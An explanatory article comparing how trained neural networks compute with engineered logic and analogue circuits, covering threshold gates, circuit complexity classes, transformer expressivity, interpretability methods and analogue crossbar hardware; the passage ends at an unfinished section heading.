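# Whether learned neural network computation resembles engineered computation

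## What is being compared, and at which level

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of one small operation. Each copy multiplies some inputs by some numbers, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed function. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the first version in 1943 as a model of nerve cells. Networks of this kind now recognise images, translate text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Digital computers and the analogue computers before them also consist of a few simple operations repeated many times, but people designed those machines part by part. Nobody designs the inner workings of a neural network that way, because an automatic procedure called training sets its numbers. How far a trained network works like an engineered machine is an open question, and the answer depends heavily on what "works like" means.

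### The unit, the network and its training

The small operation is the weighted-sum unit, also called a neuron. It takes inputs x₁ to xₙ and outputs

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

or f(w·x + b) for short. The numbers w are the weights, b is the bias, f is the activation function, and the output y is the unit's activation. Common choices for f are a step (0 below some set value, 1 from there on), tanh (a smooth curve that squeezes any sum into the range from −1 to 1) and ReLU (zero for negative sums, otherwise the sum itself).

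A unit with weights 2 and −3, bias 0.25, and inputs 1 and 0.5 computes the sum 2 − 1.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. With ReLU it outputs 0.75, with tanh about 0.64, and with a step at zero 1. If the second input rises to 1, the sum drops to −0.75, so ReLU and the step both give 0 and tanh gives about −0.64. A unit with a step and inputs of 0 or 1 is a threshold gate, which is similar to the logic gates in a computer. With ReLU or tanh, the unit passes on a magnitude, which looks more like an analogue circuit.

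A layer is a set of units that receive the same inputs, and the next layer receives their outputs. Stacking layers is useful only if the activation function f is nonlinear. If f returned the sum unchanged, two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ would compute W₂(W₁x), which a single layer with the matrix W₂W₁ could also compute.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into making a network: an architecture (which units connect to which), a dataset, an objective that measures how badly the network is doing, and a learning rule. The usual rule is gradient descent,

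θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the weights and biases, L is the error, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is a small step size. Suppose the ReLU unit above should have output 1 instead of 0.75, and take half the squared difference as the error. One step with η = 0.1 moves the weights to 2.025 and −2.9875 and the bias to 0.275, and the output rises to about 0.81. Training a language model means doing this to billions of weights at once, over a vast amount of text, with the error measured on guesses at the next word.

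That formula doesn't specify a method for the network to use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of attempts to look inside networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that people specify how models learn and not what they learn. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, quotes his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built". That is a little too strong for present purposes, because people build the architecture, which fixes the available operations and what can connect to what, while training supplies the numbers.

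Current language models use the transformer architecture. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position. Every layer adds to these vectors twice. First, attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give the others and adds a mixture of information from them. Then a block of weighted-sum units transforms each position's vector h separately, adding W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is the activation function. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour, in which attention routes and combines information while the blocks transform it and retrieve facts. Attention multiplies activations by other activations and computes its mixing weights afresh for every text, so a transformer does not consist entirely of weighted-sum units.

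### How engineers design a computer

Chip designers start from a specification of what the chip must do. They write it in a special-purpose language, and software translates it into a network of logic gates. The gates come from a library of standard cells, ready-made layouts that each perform one known function such as AND. Software then places the cells on the chip and wires them together.

*Digital Design and Computer Architecture*, the textbook by Harris and Harris, describes habits that make complex digital design manageable. One is abstraction, hiding details that do not matter for the task. Physicists work with electrons, circuit designers with transistors, and people at higher levels with gates, then adders and memories, then instructions, then programs. Another is discipline, deliberately giving up some options. Digital designers use only a few discrete voltages, and their gates push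 a slightly disturbed voltage back to its nominal value (restoration). This lets them build much larger systems than analogue designers can.

Harris and Harris illustrate the remaining habits with a flintlock rifle. The rifle divides into lock, stock and barrel, and the lock divides into smaller parts such as the hammer and flint. The stock's function is to hold the lock and barrel, and its interface is the length and position of its mounting pins. Parts made to a standard pattern are interchangeable. Electronic modules follow the same idea. According to *Structured Design Strategies*, a set of engineering guidelines, a module performs one task, has well-defined interfaces and can be tested on its own.

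*Levels and Abstractions*, a chapter from a computer-architecture textbook, defines a level more carefully. Each level has its own components, ways of combining them and laws of behaviour, but all the levels describe the same physical system. The chapter adds that the divisions between levels often match real boundaries in the machine, because designers introduced them to control complexity. That explanation doesn't apply to a trained network, because gradient descent reduces the error and its update formula has no term for clean interfaces between parts. Cleanly separated parts might still appear, but researchers have to examine the network to find out.

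### The chip and the weights

Almost all neural networks run on digital chips, and *The Mode of Computing* (2019) comes close to treating that as the end of the discussion. It argues that networks in practice are ordinary computable functions, which programmers implement with standard data structures on digital computers, and so they are Turing machines (the textbook model of a step-by-step digital computer), or at best virtual machines running on top of one. This is correct as a description of what the hardware does.

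The same style of argument, based on the physical substrate, would also make a laptop an analogue machine. Hangleiter, Carolan and Thébault (2023) point out in *Analogue Quantum Simulation* that the bits in a digital computer are continuous voltages or currents, and that a transistor's output varies continuously with its input. They propose classifying a computation by the mathematical model that describes it. By that test, a neural network is continuous in its values and discrete in its time steps, even when it runs on Google's tensor processing unit, a chip best described in discrete terms. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) also counts neural networks among the analogue models.

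Classifying a network by its mathematical model can still miss how it represents information. A formula over real numbers permits activations of any size, but training might find weights that only ever produce values close to 0 or 1, and that network would be using a digital code inside a continuous formalism. There is a similar dispute about brains. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), which discusses the theory that thinking is symbol manipulation, records a reader's objection that messy, graded nerve tissue might implement a digital virtual machine. The paper argues that hardware limits which algorithms can run on it, and that only examining neural systems can establish whether they have the architecture for symbol manipulation. Artificial networks should be examined for the same reason, and they are much easier to examine.

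Finite precision does not make the network's own code digital. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, and the chip preserves every bit of it. But if interference from elsewhere in the network changes an activation from 0.75 to 0.76, the chip stores 0.76 just as accurately, and the next layer computes with it. For the network's code to be digital, the weights would have to move the value back to 0.75.

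Engineers can also move one set of trained weights to a different kind of machine. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated memory arrays in which each cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. Input voltages drive the rows, and the currents add up along each column to give the weighted sum. The language model Phi-4 averaged 74.4% on their benchmarks in ordinary digital arithmetic, but 27.0% when transferred directly to the simulated arrays. Karfakis and Gupta then shifted and rotated the vectors going into each array and undid the change digitally afterwards, which in theory leaves the computed function unchanged. This brought accuracy back to 72.2% without retraining. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 37.4% after direct transfer and recovered to 82.9% with the same method.

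So most of a network's learned function can survive a move to different hardware if the noise is handled carefully. The multiplications between activations in attention stayed on digital hardware, as did the input and output layers. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a cluster of 16 physical analogue flash-memory chips to compare ordinary language models, which write one token after another, with diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over several rounds. The diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in their weights. A network's sensitivity to its hardware therefore depends partly on how it performs its task.

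### Five levels of resemblance

A claim that a network computes "like" an engineered machine can hold or fail at each of these levels:

1. Physical machine: a graphics chip and an array of analogue memory cells are different machines, though both can evaluate the same trained weights.
2. Elementary operation: a logic gate turns a few bits into one bit, while a weighted-sum unit turns any number of magnitudes into one magnitude.
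3. Coding of signals: a digital adder holds the number 5 as high, low and high voltage on three wires, where a network might hold it as the size of one activation or as a pattern across hundreds.
4. Algorithm: two systems can both add 27 and 45 correctly, one by carrying a digit and the other by a procedure that has no carrying in it.
5. Organisation into parts: a processor may have one adder that many instructions share, whereas a network may have one such part, several overlapping ones, or nothing that separates cleanly.

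A slide rule shows how independent the levels are. Like a pocket calculator, it multiplies, but it represents numbers as lengths and multiplies by adding logarithms.

The five levels above build on those of the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and algorithm it uses, and their physical realisation. He illustrated the first with a cash register, where the order of the items doesn't affect the total because of how addition works, whatever is inside the register. The five levels mostly concern systems that already solve the same problem, and they divide Marr's other two levels into finer ones. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to language models and treats a network's weights and units as its physical realisation, which would put the chip and the computation that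 the weights specify at the same level.

The boundaries between levels are partly conventional. Ku and colleagues mention rival schemes and warn that algorithm and implementation are hard to separate in neural networks. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without some interpretation of what the activations represent, the only algorithm anyone can identify in a trained network is the forward pass, the full sequence of multiplications and additions from input to output. That description fits every network, so it doesn't explain how any particular one works.

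### Tools for looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's computation from its weights and activations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as translating inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. The obstacle is complexity rather than access. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight and activation, which is far more than a neuroscientist can hope for.

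The guiding analogy compares a neural network to compiled software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from 2022, Chris Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs the program, and its activations to the contents of memory. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes that programmers write source code and then compile it, but training produces parameters directly from an objective, so the network never had source code. Interpretability researchers try to produce some after the fact. The analogy is useful, but it assumes that the network contains something program-like to recover, which is a good part of what the comparison with engineered machines has to establish.

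Some tools only observe the network, and the simplest is inspecting weights. A weight on its own is just a number linking two units whose roles are unknown. Researchers can start to interpret it once they know which features it connects. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations and sometimes as a single neuron. In his talk, Olah shows an image network's car detector, whose weights make it respond to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. But many neurons respond to several unrelated features, which makes their weights much harder to interpret.

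Other tools intervene on the network. Ablation, for example, removes part of it or holds that part constant to see what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes zero ablation, which replaces activations with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces them with their average over a dataset. A unit that normally outputs values near 5 may never output 0, so zero ablation can break the network for reasons unrelated to the unit's function.

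Activation patching replaces a network's activations with those from another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes the procedure as three runs. Researchers run the network on a clean prompt and save its activations, run it on a corrupted prompt that spoils the answer, and then repeat the corrupted run with one component's activation restored from the clean run. If the right answer returns, that component carried information that mattered. The paper found that the results depend on details such as how researchers corrupt the prompt, and it recommends swapping in ordinary words so that the network keeps behaving normally.

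*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the method to language models that count letters in words, changing the word, the target letter or both. It scores each patch as

(Δpatched − Δcorrupted) / (Δclean − Δcorrupted),

where Δ measures performance on the clean prompt's correct answer. If Δ is 4 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 3 after patching, the patch has restored 4/5 of the difference. A patch can only reveal what differs between the two prompts. When both ask for a letter count, whatever the network uses to recognise a counting question is active in both runs, and swapping it changes nothing.

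Restoring an answer and breaking one are also different tests. Barez and colleagues call a set of components necessary for a behaviour if removing the set degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the set still produces the behaviour when all other components receive activations from a corrupted run. Researchers look for a learned circuit, a subset of units and connections that carries out an identifiable computation, that is small and passes both tests, but they rarely find one. The survey estimates that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour. Networks also often have redundant pathways, so ablating one may have no effect even if the network was using it to produce the behaviour.

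## The weighted-sum unit as a logic gate

McCulloch and Pitts designed their 1943 neuron to do logic. At each discrete time step, a neuron adds the signals from other neurons, counting excitatory connections as positive and inhibitory ones as negative. It fires (1) if the total reaches its threshold and does not fire (0) otherwise. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these neurons can compute every logical function of their inputs. They also remarked that such a network would match a Turing machine if it were given a tape and a read-write head.

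Their neuron is a threshold gate. It outputs 1 when w·x ≥ T and 0 otherwise, where the threshold T is the negative of the bias b.

### Common gates, and one that a single unit cannot compute

Choosing the weights and the threshold turns the unit into a familiar gate:

| Gate | Weights | Threshold T |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | 2 |
| OR | 1, 1 | 1 |
| NOT | −1 | 0 |
| Majority of three | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |

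AND and OR differ only in the threshold:

| x₁ | x₂ | Sum | AND (sum ≥ 2) | OR (sum ≥ 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For NOT, an input of 0 gives the sum 0, which reaches the threshold, so the output is 1. An input of 1 gives −1, so the output is 0. Majority has eight possible inputs, but only the number of 1s matters. The four inputs with at most one 1 (000, 001, 010, 100) fall short of the threshold, and the other four (011, 101, 110, 111) reach it.

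Weights of −1 and −1 with a threshold of −1 give NAND, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. NAND gates alone can implement any logic circuit, so a network of threshold gates can too.

A single threshold gate is more limited. It cannot compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose some weights w₁ and w₂ and some threshold T did the job. The four rows of the truth table would then require:

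- 0 < T, because inputs 0, 0 must give 0
- w₂ ≥ T, because inputs 0, 1 must give 1
- w₁ ≥ T, because inputs 1, 0 must give 1
- w₁ + w₂ < T, because inputs 1, 1 must give 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2T. Since T is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be larger than T, which contradicts the last condition.

The four possible pairs of input bits are the corners of a square, and a threshold gate divides them with a straight line, outputting 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Functions that a line (or, with more inputs, a plane or hyperplane) can divide this way are called linearly separable. XOR is not linearly separable because it outputs 1 at two opposite corners, and no line can separate those from the other two. Of the 16 functions of two bits, all but XOR and its negation are linearly separable. With four bits, only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions are linearly separable.

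A second layer solves the problem. Two gates compute OR and AND of the inputs, and a third gate with weights 1 and −1 and threshold 1 combines them:

| x₁ | x₂ | OR | AND | OR − AND | Output (≥ 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same trick works for parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. For n inputs, the first layer has n gates, and gate k fires if at least k inputs are 1. The output gate adds their outputs with alternating signs, +1, −1, +1 and so on, and fires if the total is at least 1. If three of five inputs are 1, the first three gates fire and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the output is 1. If four inputs are 1, the total is 0, so the output is 0.

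Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on perceptrons (an early kind of trainable threshold unit) analyzed networks in which each first-layer unit receives only a small part of the input. It proved that such networks cannot compute parity without at least one unit connected to every input. Popular histories sometimes credit the book with showing that neural networks cannot compute XOR, but Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks can.

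### Where a threshold gate is stronger than a standard gate

The standard cells in a chip library usually have a few inputs. A threshold gate can have any number, so it can compute the majority of 100 bits in one operation. A conventional chip would count the bits with a tree of adders and then compare the total with 50.

A threshold gate's inputs can also have unequal weights. For example, a single gate can compare two three-bit numbers A and B if A's bits have the weights 4, 2 and 1, B's bits have the weights −4, −2 and −1, and the threshold is 0. The weighted sum is then A − B, so the gate outputs 1 if A is at least as large as B and 0 otherwise. When A is 5, a B of 6 gives a sum of −1 and an output of 0, while a B of 3 gives a sum of 2 and an output of 1. A single threshold gate can compute the carry out of a binary addition in much the same way.

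The drawback is that the weights can be very large. Comparing two 32-bit numbers this way requires a weight as large as 2,147,483,648, and the gate must still distinguish a sum of 0 from a sum of −1. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) cites the general results that integer weights of size at most 2^O(m log m) are enough for any threshold gate with m inputs, and that some gates need exponentially large weights. So although a threshold gate's output is digital, a physical version that adds currents or magnetic fields would need a very accurate analogue sum. Engineers built threshold logic in the 1960s from magnetic cores and several other components, and they had a training procedure called "single-threshold-element synthesis by iteration".

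The main advantage of a weighted-sum unit is that it counts many inputs at once. Unequal weights are mostly a convenience, since connecting an input three times gives it a weight of 3. For weights too large for this, Krishnan and Mossel cite proofs that majority gates can simulate any threshold circuit with only a constant-factor increase in depth.

### Circuits of constant depth

Complexity theorists measure that advantage by how a circuit must grow with its input. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which roughly determines how long the circuit takes, because gates on separate paths can work simultaneously. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines the two classes that matter most here. Both contain families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length n, whose depth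 stays constant as n grows and whose size grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Gates may have any number of inputs.

- AC0 allows AND, OR and NOT gates.
- TC0 allows majority gates as well.

The definition of TC0 is close to that of a feedforward neural network. *Perfect diffusion is TC0* (2025) calls a threshold gate a binary neuron, and counts a family of networks as TC0 if a constant bounds their depth and a polynomial bounds their number of neurons. Theorists usually also require uniformity, meaning that one simple algorithm must generate every circuit in the family. Without such a rule, each circuit could have the answer to an unsolvable problem built into it.

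The classes need very different numbers of gates to compute parity. The construction above uses n + 1 threshold gates in two layers. An OR of ANDs, where each AND takes inputs or their negations, needs 2^(n−1) ANDs. Each AND must include all n inputs, because if one were missing, flipping it would change the parity while the AND stayed on. Each AND is therefore on for only one input pattern, so the circuit needs one AND for every pattern with an odd number of 1s. For 32 bits, that is more than two billion ANDs, compared with 33 threshold gates.

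Adding layers reduces the number of gates needed to compute parity, but at any fixed depth that number still grows faster than every polynomial. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a proof, checked by the proof software Lean, that for any fixed depth d ≥ 2 and large enough n, AND/OR/NOT circuits for parity need at least exp(Ω(n^(1/(d−1)))) gates. The exponent grows like √n at depth 3 and like the cube root of n at depth 4. The proof fixes some of the inputs so that the lower layers simplify and the circuit loses a level, then repeats the process. It can do this because the smaller circuit still computes the parity of the remaining inputs, possibly negated.

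Majority is also outside AC0, which follows from the result for parity. Adding constant 0s and 1s to a majority gate's inputs can make it output 1 exactly when at least a chosen number of the original inputs are 1. If small constant-depth AND/OR/NOT circuits could compute majority, they could therefore replace every gate in the two-layer parity construction, and parity would be in AC0.

A chip can still compute the parity of 32 bits with only 31 two-input XOR gates, arranged as a tree with five levels. But the tree gets deeper as the input gets longer, while the threshold version always has two layers.

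TC0 contains sorting, and multiplication and division of n-bit numbers. Nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside it, and Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question as open in August 2026. Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis note in *Applicative theories can count* (2026) that even functions computable by logarithmic-depth circuits might coincide with those in the counting hierarchy, which contains problems thought to be much harder than anything in polynomial time. Anthropic's November 2026 proof that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply, doesn't change this. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof does not imply even the corresponding separation for AND/OR/NOT circuits.

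### Making gates from smooth units

Modern units use ReLU or tanh rather than a step, but they can approximate one. The sigmoid function σ(kx) = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), a rescaled tanh, gets closer to a step as k grows. It always equals 1/2 at x = 0, so the cutoff should lie between the sums that can occur. For AND, set x = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. With k = 10, the output is 0.993 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.007 otherwise. With k = 1, the output is 0.62 when both inputs are 1 and 0.38 when only one is, which is too close together to work well as a gate.

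Two ReLUs can do better. The function

(ReLU(x + δ) − ReLU(x))/δ

is 0 for x ≤ −δ, rises in a straight line, and is exactly 1 for x ≥ 0. With 0/1 inputs, integer weights and an integer threshold, x = w·x − T (the weighted sum minus the threshold) is always an integer, so it never falls strictly between −1 and 0. Krishnan and Mossel use this to prove that ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) reproduces any such threshold gate exactly. Replacing every gate of a threshold circuit with this pair at most doubles the depth.

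The choice of δ and the cutoff matters when the inputs are slightly wrong. With s = x₁ + x₂, the exact construction for AND is ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2). If the inputs are 1 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, it outputs 0.1 and passes the error on. Two ReLUs are also enough for restoration if the ramp is steeper and sits in the middle of the gap. For example, (ReLU(s − 1.4) − ReLU(s − 1.6))/0.2 outputs 0 for s = 1.1 and 1 for s = 1.9.

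A single ReLU can compute simple gates. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is AND, and ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is NOR, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. Like NAND, NOR is enough to build every logic circuit.

ReLU units can also pass magnitudes to each other. Krishnan and Mossel show that this makes them stronger than gates, but only with infinite precision, which no physical machine has. Their example function assigns a prime number to each of n input bits and returns the square root of the product of the primes whose bits are 1. For three bits with the primes 2, 3 and 5, the input 101 gives √10. A ReLU network of constant width can compute this function exactly in n + 1 layers by multiplying in one factor per layer, while a network with only d layers needs a width w such that w^d grows at least as fast as 2^n. But if the answer only has to be correct to N bits, a TC0 circuit of size polynomial in n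 and N can compute it by adding logarithms and then exponentiating.

### Transformers as threshold circuits

A TC0 circuit family can also compute one forward pass of a transformer, despite the multiplications in attention, if the transformer has a fixed number of layers, a context length polynomial in n, and numbers of O(log n) bits. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the basic theorem in 2023, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates it in this form.

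The proof goes layer by layer. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute attention's mixing weights and average n vectors of such numbers. A network with a fixed number of layers needs only a fixed number of these circuits in sequence.

The averaging requires threshold gates and also makes precision matter. To spread attention evenly over 1,000 positions, a transformer gives each a weight of 1/1,000. With eight binary digits after the point, the smallest positive number is 1/256, so the weight rounds to zero. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer with a constant number of bits can only recognise languages in AC0, so it cannot recognise parity or majority for long enough inputs. The same limit applies at any precision if each attention head selects only the best-scoring position.

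These theorems give upper limits, and an ordinary transformer may fall short of them. Its attention compares every pair of the n input positions, which takes roughly n² operations and leaves no obvious way to evaluate a circuit with n³ gates. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives exact results for transformers with filler symbols appended to the input, which provide more positions to work in. With polynomially many fillers and enough bits per position to tell positions apart, constant precision gives exactly AC0 and logarithmic precision gives exactly TC0. Using wider vectors or more than logarithmic precision does not change the class. Running the same block of layers repeatedly does expand it, because the circuit becomes deeper. About log n repetitions at logarithmic precision give TC1, the class of circuits whose depth grows like log n.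 Svete and colleagues conjecture that ordinary transformers without fillers cannot reach all of AC0 or TC0.

The limit of TC0 applies to a single forward pass. Chatbots feed each token they write back in as input, so a model that writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) runs the network many times in sequence. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the results, in which n is the length of the original input and every row assumes O(log n) bits of precision:

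| Intermediate tokens | Type of attention | What the transformer can decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | Softmax or average-hard | Only problems in TC0 |
| O(log n) | Softmax | Only problems in TC0 |
| O(n) | Average-hard | Only problems solvable in quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Average-hard | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Softmax | Anything a Turing machine can |

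Real models use softmax attention. Average-hard attention, a simplification common in proofs, divides its weight equally among the positions with the highest score.

Parity shows why writing intermediate results helps. Given 1011, a model can write the running parity after each bit (1, 1, 0, 1), so each new token takes only one XOR of the previous token and the next bit. The general proofs simulate a Turing machine in a similar way. The generated tokens record the machine's moves. At each step, the transformer adds up the moves to locate the machine's head, then retrieves the symbol last written there.

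Generating about log n extra tokens, or ten for a thousand-token input, does not let a model solve problems outside TC0. Polynomially many tokens are enough to solve any problem solvable in polynomial time. This is a gain over TC0 only if the two classes differ, which most researchers believe but no one has proved.

These results all concern inputs that grow without limit, whereas any particular model has a fixed context window and fixed precision. Logarithmic precision is at least a realistic assumption, because distinguishing the positions in a window of 256,000 tokens takes 18 bits, which is between the 16-bit and 32-bit formats that chips commonly use.

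### What networks can implement and what training produces

Neural networks can provably implement any logic circuit. Someone with a circuit diagram can replace every gate with one or two ReLU units and copy the wiring, and people have written by hand the weights of a network that computes the cryptographic function MD5. The proof is almost no evidence about whether training produces units that behave as gates, which is an empirical question.

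Theorems relating transformers to threshold circuits don't settle whether a transformer's units act as logic gates, because they compare only the functions that the two can compute. A threshold circuit that simulates a transformer has to put the bits of each activation on separate wires and use many gates for a single multiplication, and none of its gates needs to correspond to a unit in the network.

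Results about capacity also don't cover how training finds the weights. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) finds that rewarding a transformer for its final results leads it to reason only if the training data are right.

Gradient descent has difficulty training units that act like logic gates. A step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient doesn't show which way to move the weights. Steep sigmoids have nearly the same problem. At a distance of 0.5 from the cutoff, σ(kx) has a slope of 0.24 for k = 1, about 0.07 for k = 10, and less than one ten-millionth for k = 40. Training could still end with gate-like units, but those units would have to respond by degrees first. Once a sigmoid unit was firmly on or off for every training example, its weights would barely move.

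The weights of a ReLU unit don't determine whether it is acting as a gate. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND if its inputs are always 0 or 1, but if they are 0.9 and 0.8, it outputs 0.7, a value that depends on their magnitudes. Researchers therefore have to record the unit's activations on many inputs and check whether they cluster around two values. They can then replace the unit with a hard step and test whether the network still works. If its performance collapses, the later layers were using the magnitudes.

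## The weighted-sum unit as an analogue circuit

When later layers use the size of a unit's output, the unit is more like an analogue circuit than a logic circuit. Engineers have long built analogue circuits that add voltages in fixed proportions. The standard one is the summing amplifier, which matches the formula w·x + b term by term.

### The summing amplifier

The circuit uses an operational amplifier (op-amp), which multiplies the difference between its two input voltages by a very large factor, often 100,000 or more. One input connects to ground, at 0 volts. Each signal voltage V_i reaches the other input through its own resistor R_i, and a feedback resistor R_f runs from the output back to that same input. The output follows in four steps:

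1. The feedback holds the second input very close to 0 volts. If it rose even slightly, the amplifier would swing its output far negative and pull the input back down.
2. Each signal resistor therefore has V_i at one end and 0 at the other. By Ohm's law it carries a current of V_i/R_i.
3. Almost no current enters the op-amp itself. By Kirchhoff's current law (the currents into a junction equal the currents out), the signal currents add up and the total flows on through R_f.
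4. Across R_f the voltage falls from 0 by R_f times the total current, which gives

V_out = −R_f (V₁/R₁ + V₂/R₂ + … + Vₙ/Rₙ).

Each ratio R_f/R_i is a weight, and a constant voltage through one more resistor supplies the bias. For example, a unit might have weights 2 and −3, bias 0.25, and inputs 1 and 0.5, with an R_f of 6 kΩ. The first input, 1 volt, goes through a 3 kΩ resistor. Resistors can't have negative resistance, so an inverting amplifier first changes the second input to −0.5 volts, which then goes through a 2 kΩ resistor. A constant 1 volt through 24 kΩ provides the bias. The currents are 0.333, −0.25 and 0.042 milliamps, which add up to 0.125, so the output is −0.75 volts. Another inverter changes this to the correct answer, +0.75.

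An op-amp's output cannot exceed its supply voltage, typically ±15 volts, so it clips any larger sum. The real circuit therefore follows the formula between those limits and is flat beyond them, like a rough tanh. A matched pair of transistors gives a true tanh, and a diode in the feedback path gives a ReLU. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, describes a "zero limiting" circuit of the ReLU shape in the analogue computers of the mid-20th century. It could model slack between gears, where the second gear stays still until the first has taken up the slack. Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, recalls that almost all neural networks used tanh until 2010, when Vinod Nair found that they learned better with ReLU.

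Analogue computers also had arbitrary function generators, which approximated a curve, even one with no known formula, by joining straight segments. A layer of ReLU units feeding a plain sum does the same, with each unit adding one bend. For example, ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(x − 1) equals x² at x = 0, 1 and 2, and is 0.25 too high at x = 1.5.

A feedforward network resembles the parts of an analogue computer more than the whole machine. Most analogue computers solved differential equations. In Maley's example, an adder, two integrators and a few other components feed back into one another, and the output voltage oscillates like a weight on a spring. A feedforward network has the adders and function generators but no integrators, and its values do not change continuously over time.

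### The digital-to-analogue converter

A summing amplifier becomes a digital-to-analogue converter if its inputs are bits and each weight is twice the next. Suppose a 1 is 5 volts, a 0 is 0 volts, and R_f is 8 kΩ:

| Bit | Resistor | Weight | Contribution if the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eights | 10 kΩ | 0.8 | 4 V |
| Fours | 20 kΩ | 0.4 | 2 V |
| Twos | 40 kΩ | 0.2 | 1 V |
| Ones | 80 kΩ | 0.1 | 0.5 V |

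The number 11 is 1011 in binary, so the output (leaving out the minus sign) is 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5 volts, or 11 steps of half a volt. The circuit is a weighted-sum unit whose activation function returns the sum unchanged. A threshold gate that compares two binary numbers has the same doubling weights, but it keeps only the sign of the sum. A small network trained on binary addition has learned weights with a similar pattern.

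The error in the largest weight must be smaller than the smallest weight. In the 4-bit converter the top bit contributes eight steps, so an error of about 6% in its weight moves the output by half a step. In an 8-bit converter the top bit contributes 128 steps, and an error of only 0.4% moves the output by the same amount. Each additional bit halves the tolerance, which falls to about 0.0015% at 16 bits.

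### The crossbar array

A layer needs many weighted sums of the same inputs, and a crossbar array computes them all together. Horizontal wires carry the input voltages, vertical wires collect currents, and a memory cell joins each horizontal wire to each vertical one. The cell in row i and column j stores a weight as its conductance G_ij, the reciprocal of its resistance. If circuitry at the foot of each column holds the column at 0 volts, Ohm's law gives a current of G_ij V_i through each cell, and Kirchhoff's law adds the currents down the column:

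I_j = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + … + GₙⱼVₙ.

If two rows are held at 0.2 and 0.1 volts, a column with conductances of 2 and 1 millisiemens carries 0.5 milliamps, and a column with conductances of 0.5 and 3 millisiemens carries 0.4 milliamps. An array with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns does a million multiplications at once. Conductances cannot be negative, so designers commonly use two cells per weight and subtract one current from the other.

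The appeal of analogue circuits is their lower energy use. Mead estimates that conventional digital hardware loses a factor of more than 1,000 in energy efficiency, mostly by moving data around the chip instead of using it where it originates. In a crossbar, the weights stay where the multiplication happens. But the inputs usually come from digital circuits and the results go back to them, so the array needs converters at its edges. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) lists the limited precision of these converters as one source of error, along with noise on the inputs and the finite number of conductances a cell can hold.

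### What analogue coding costs

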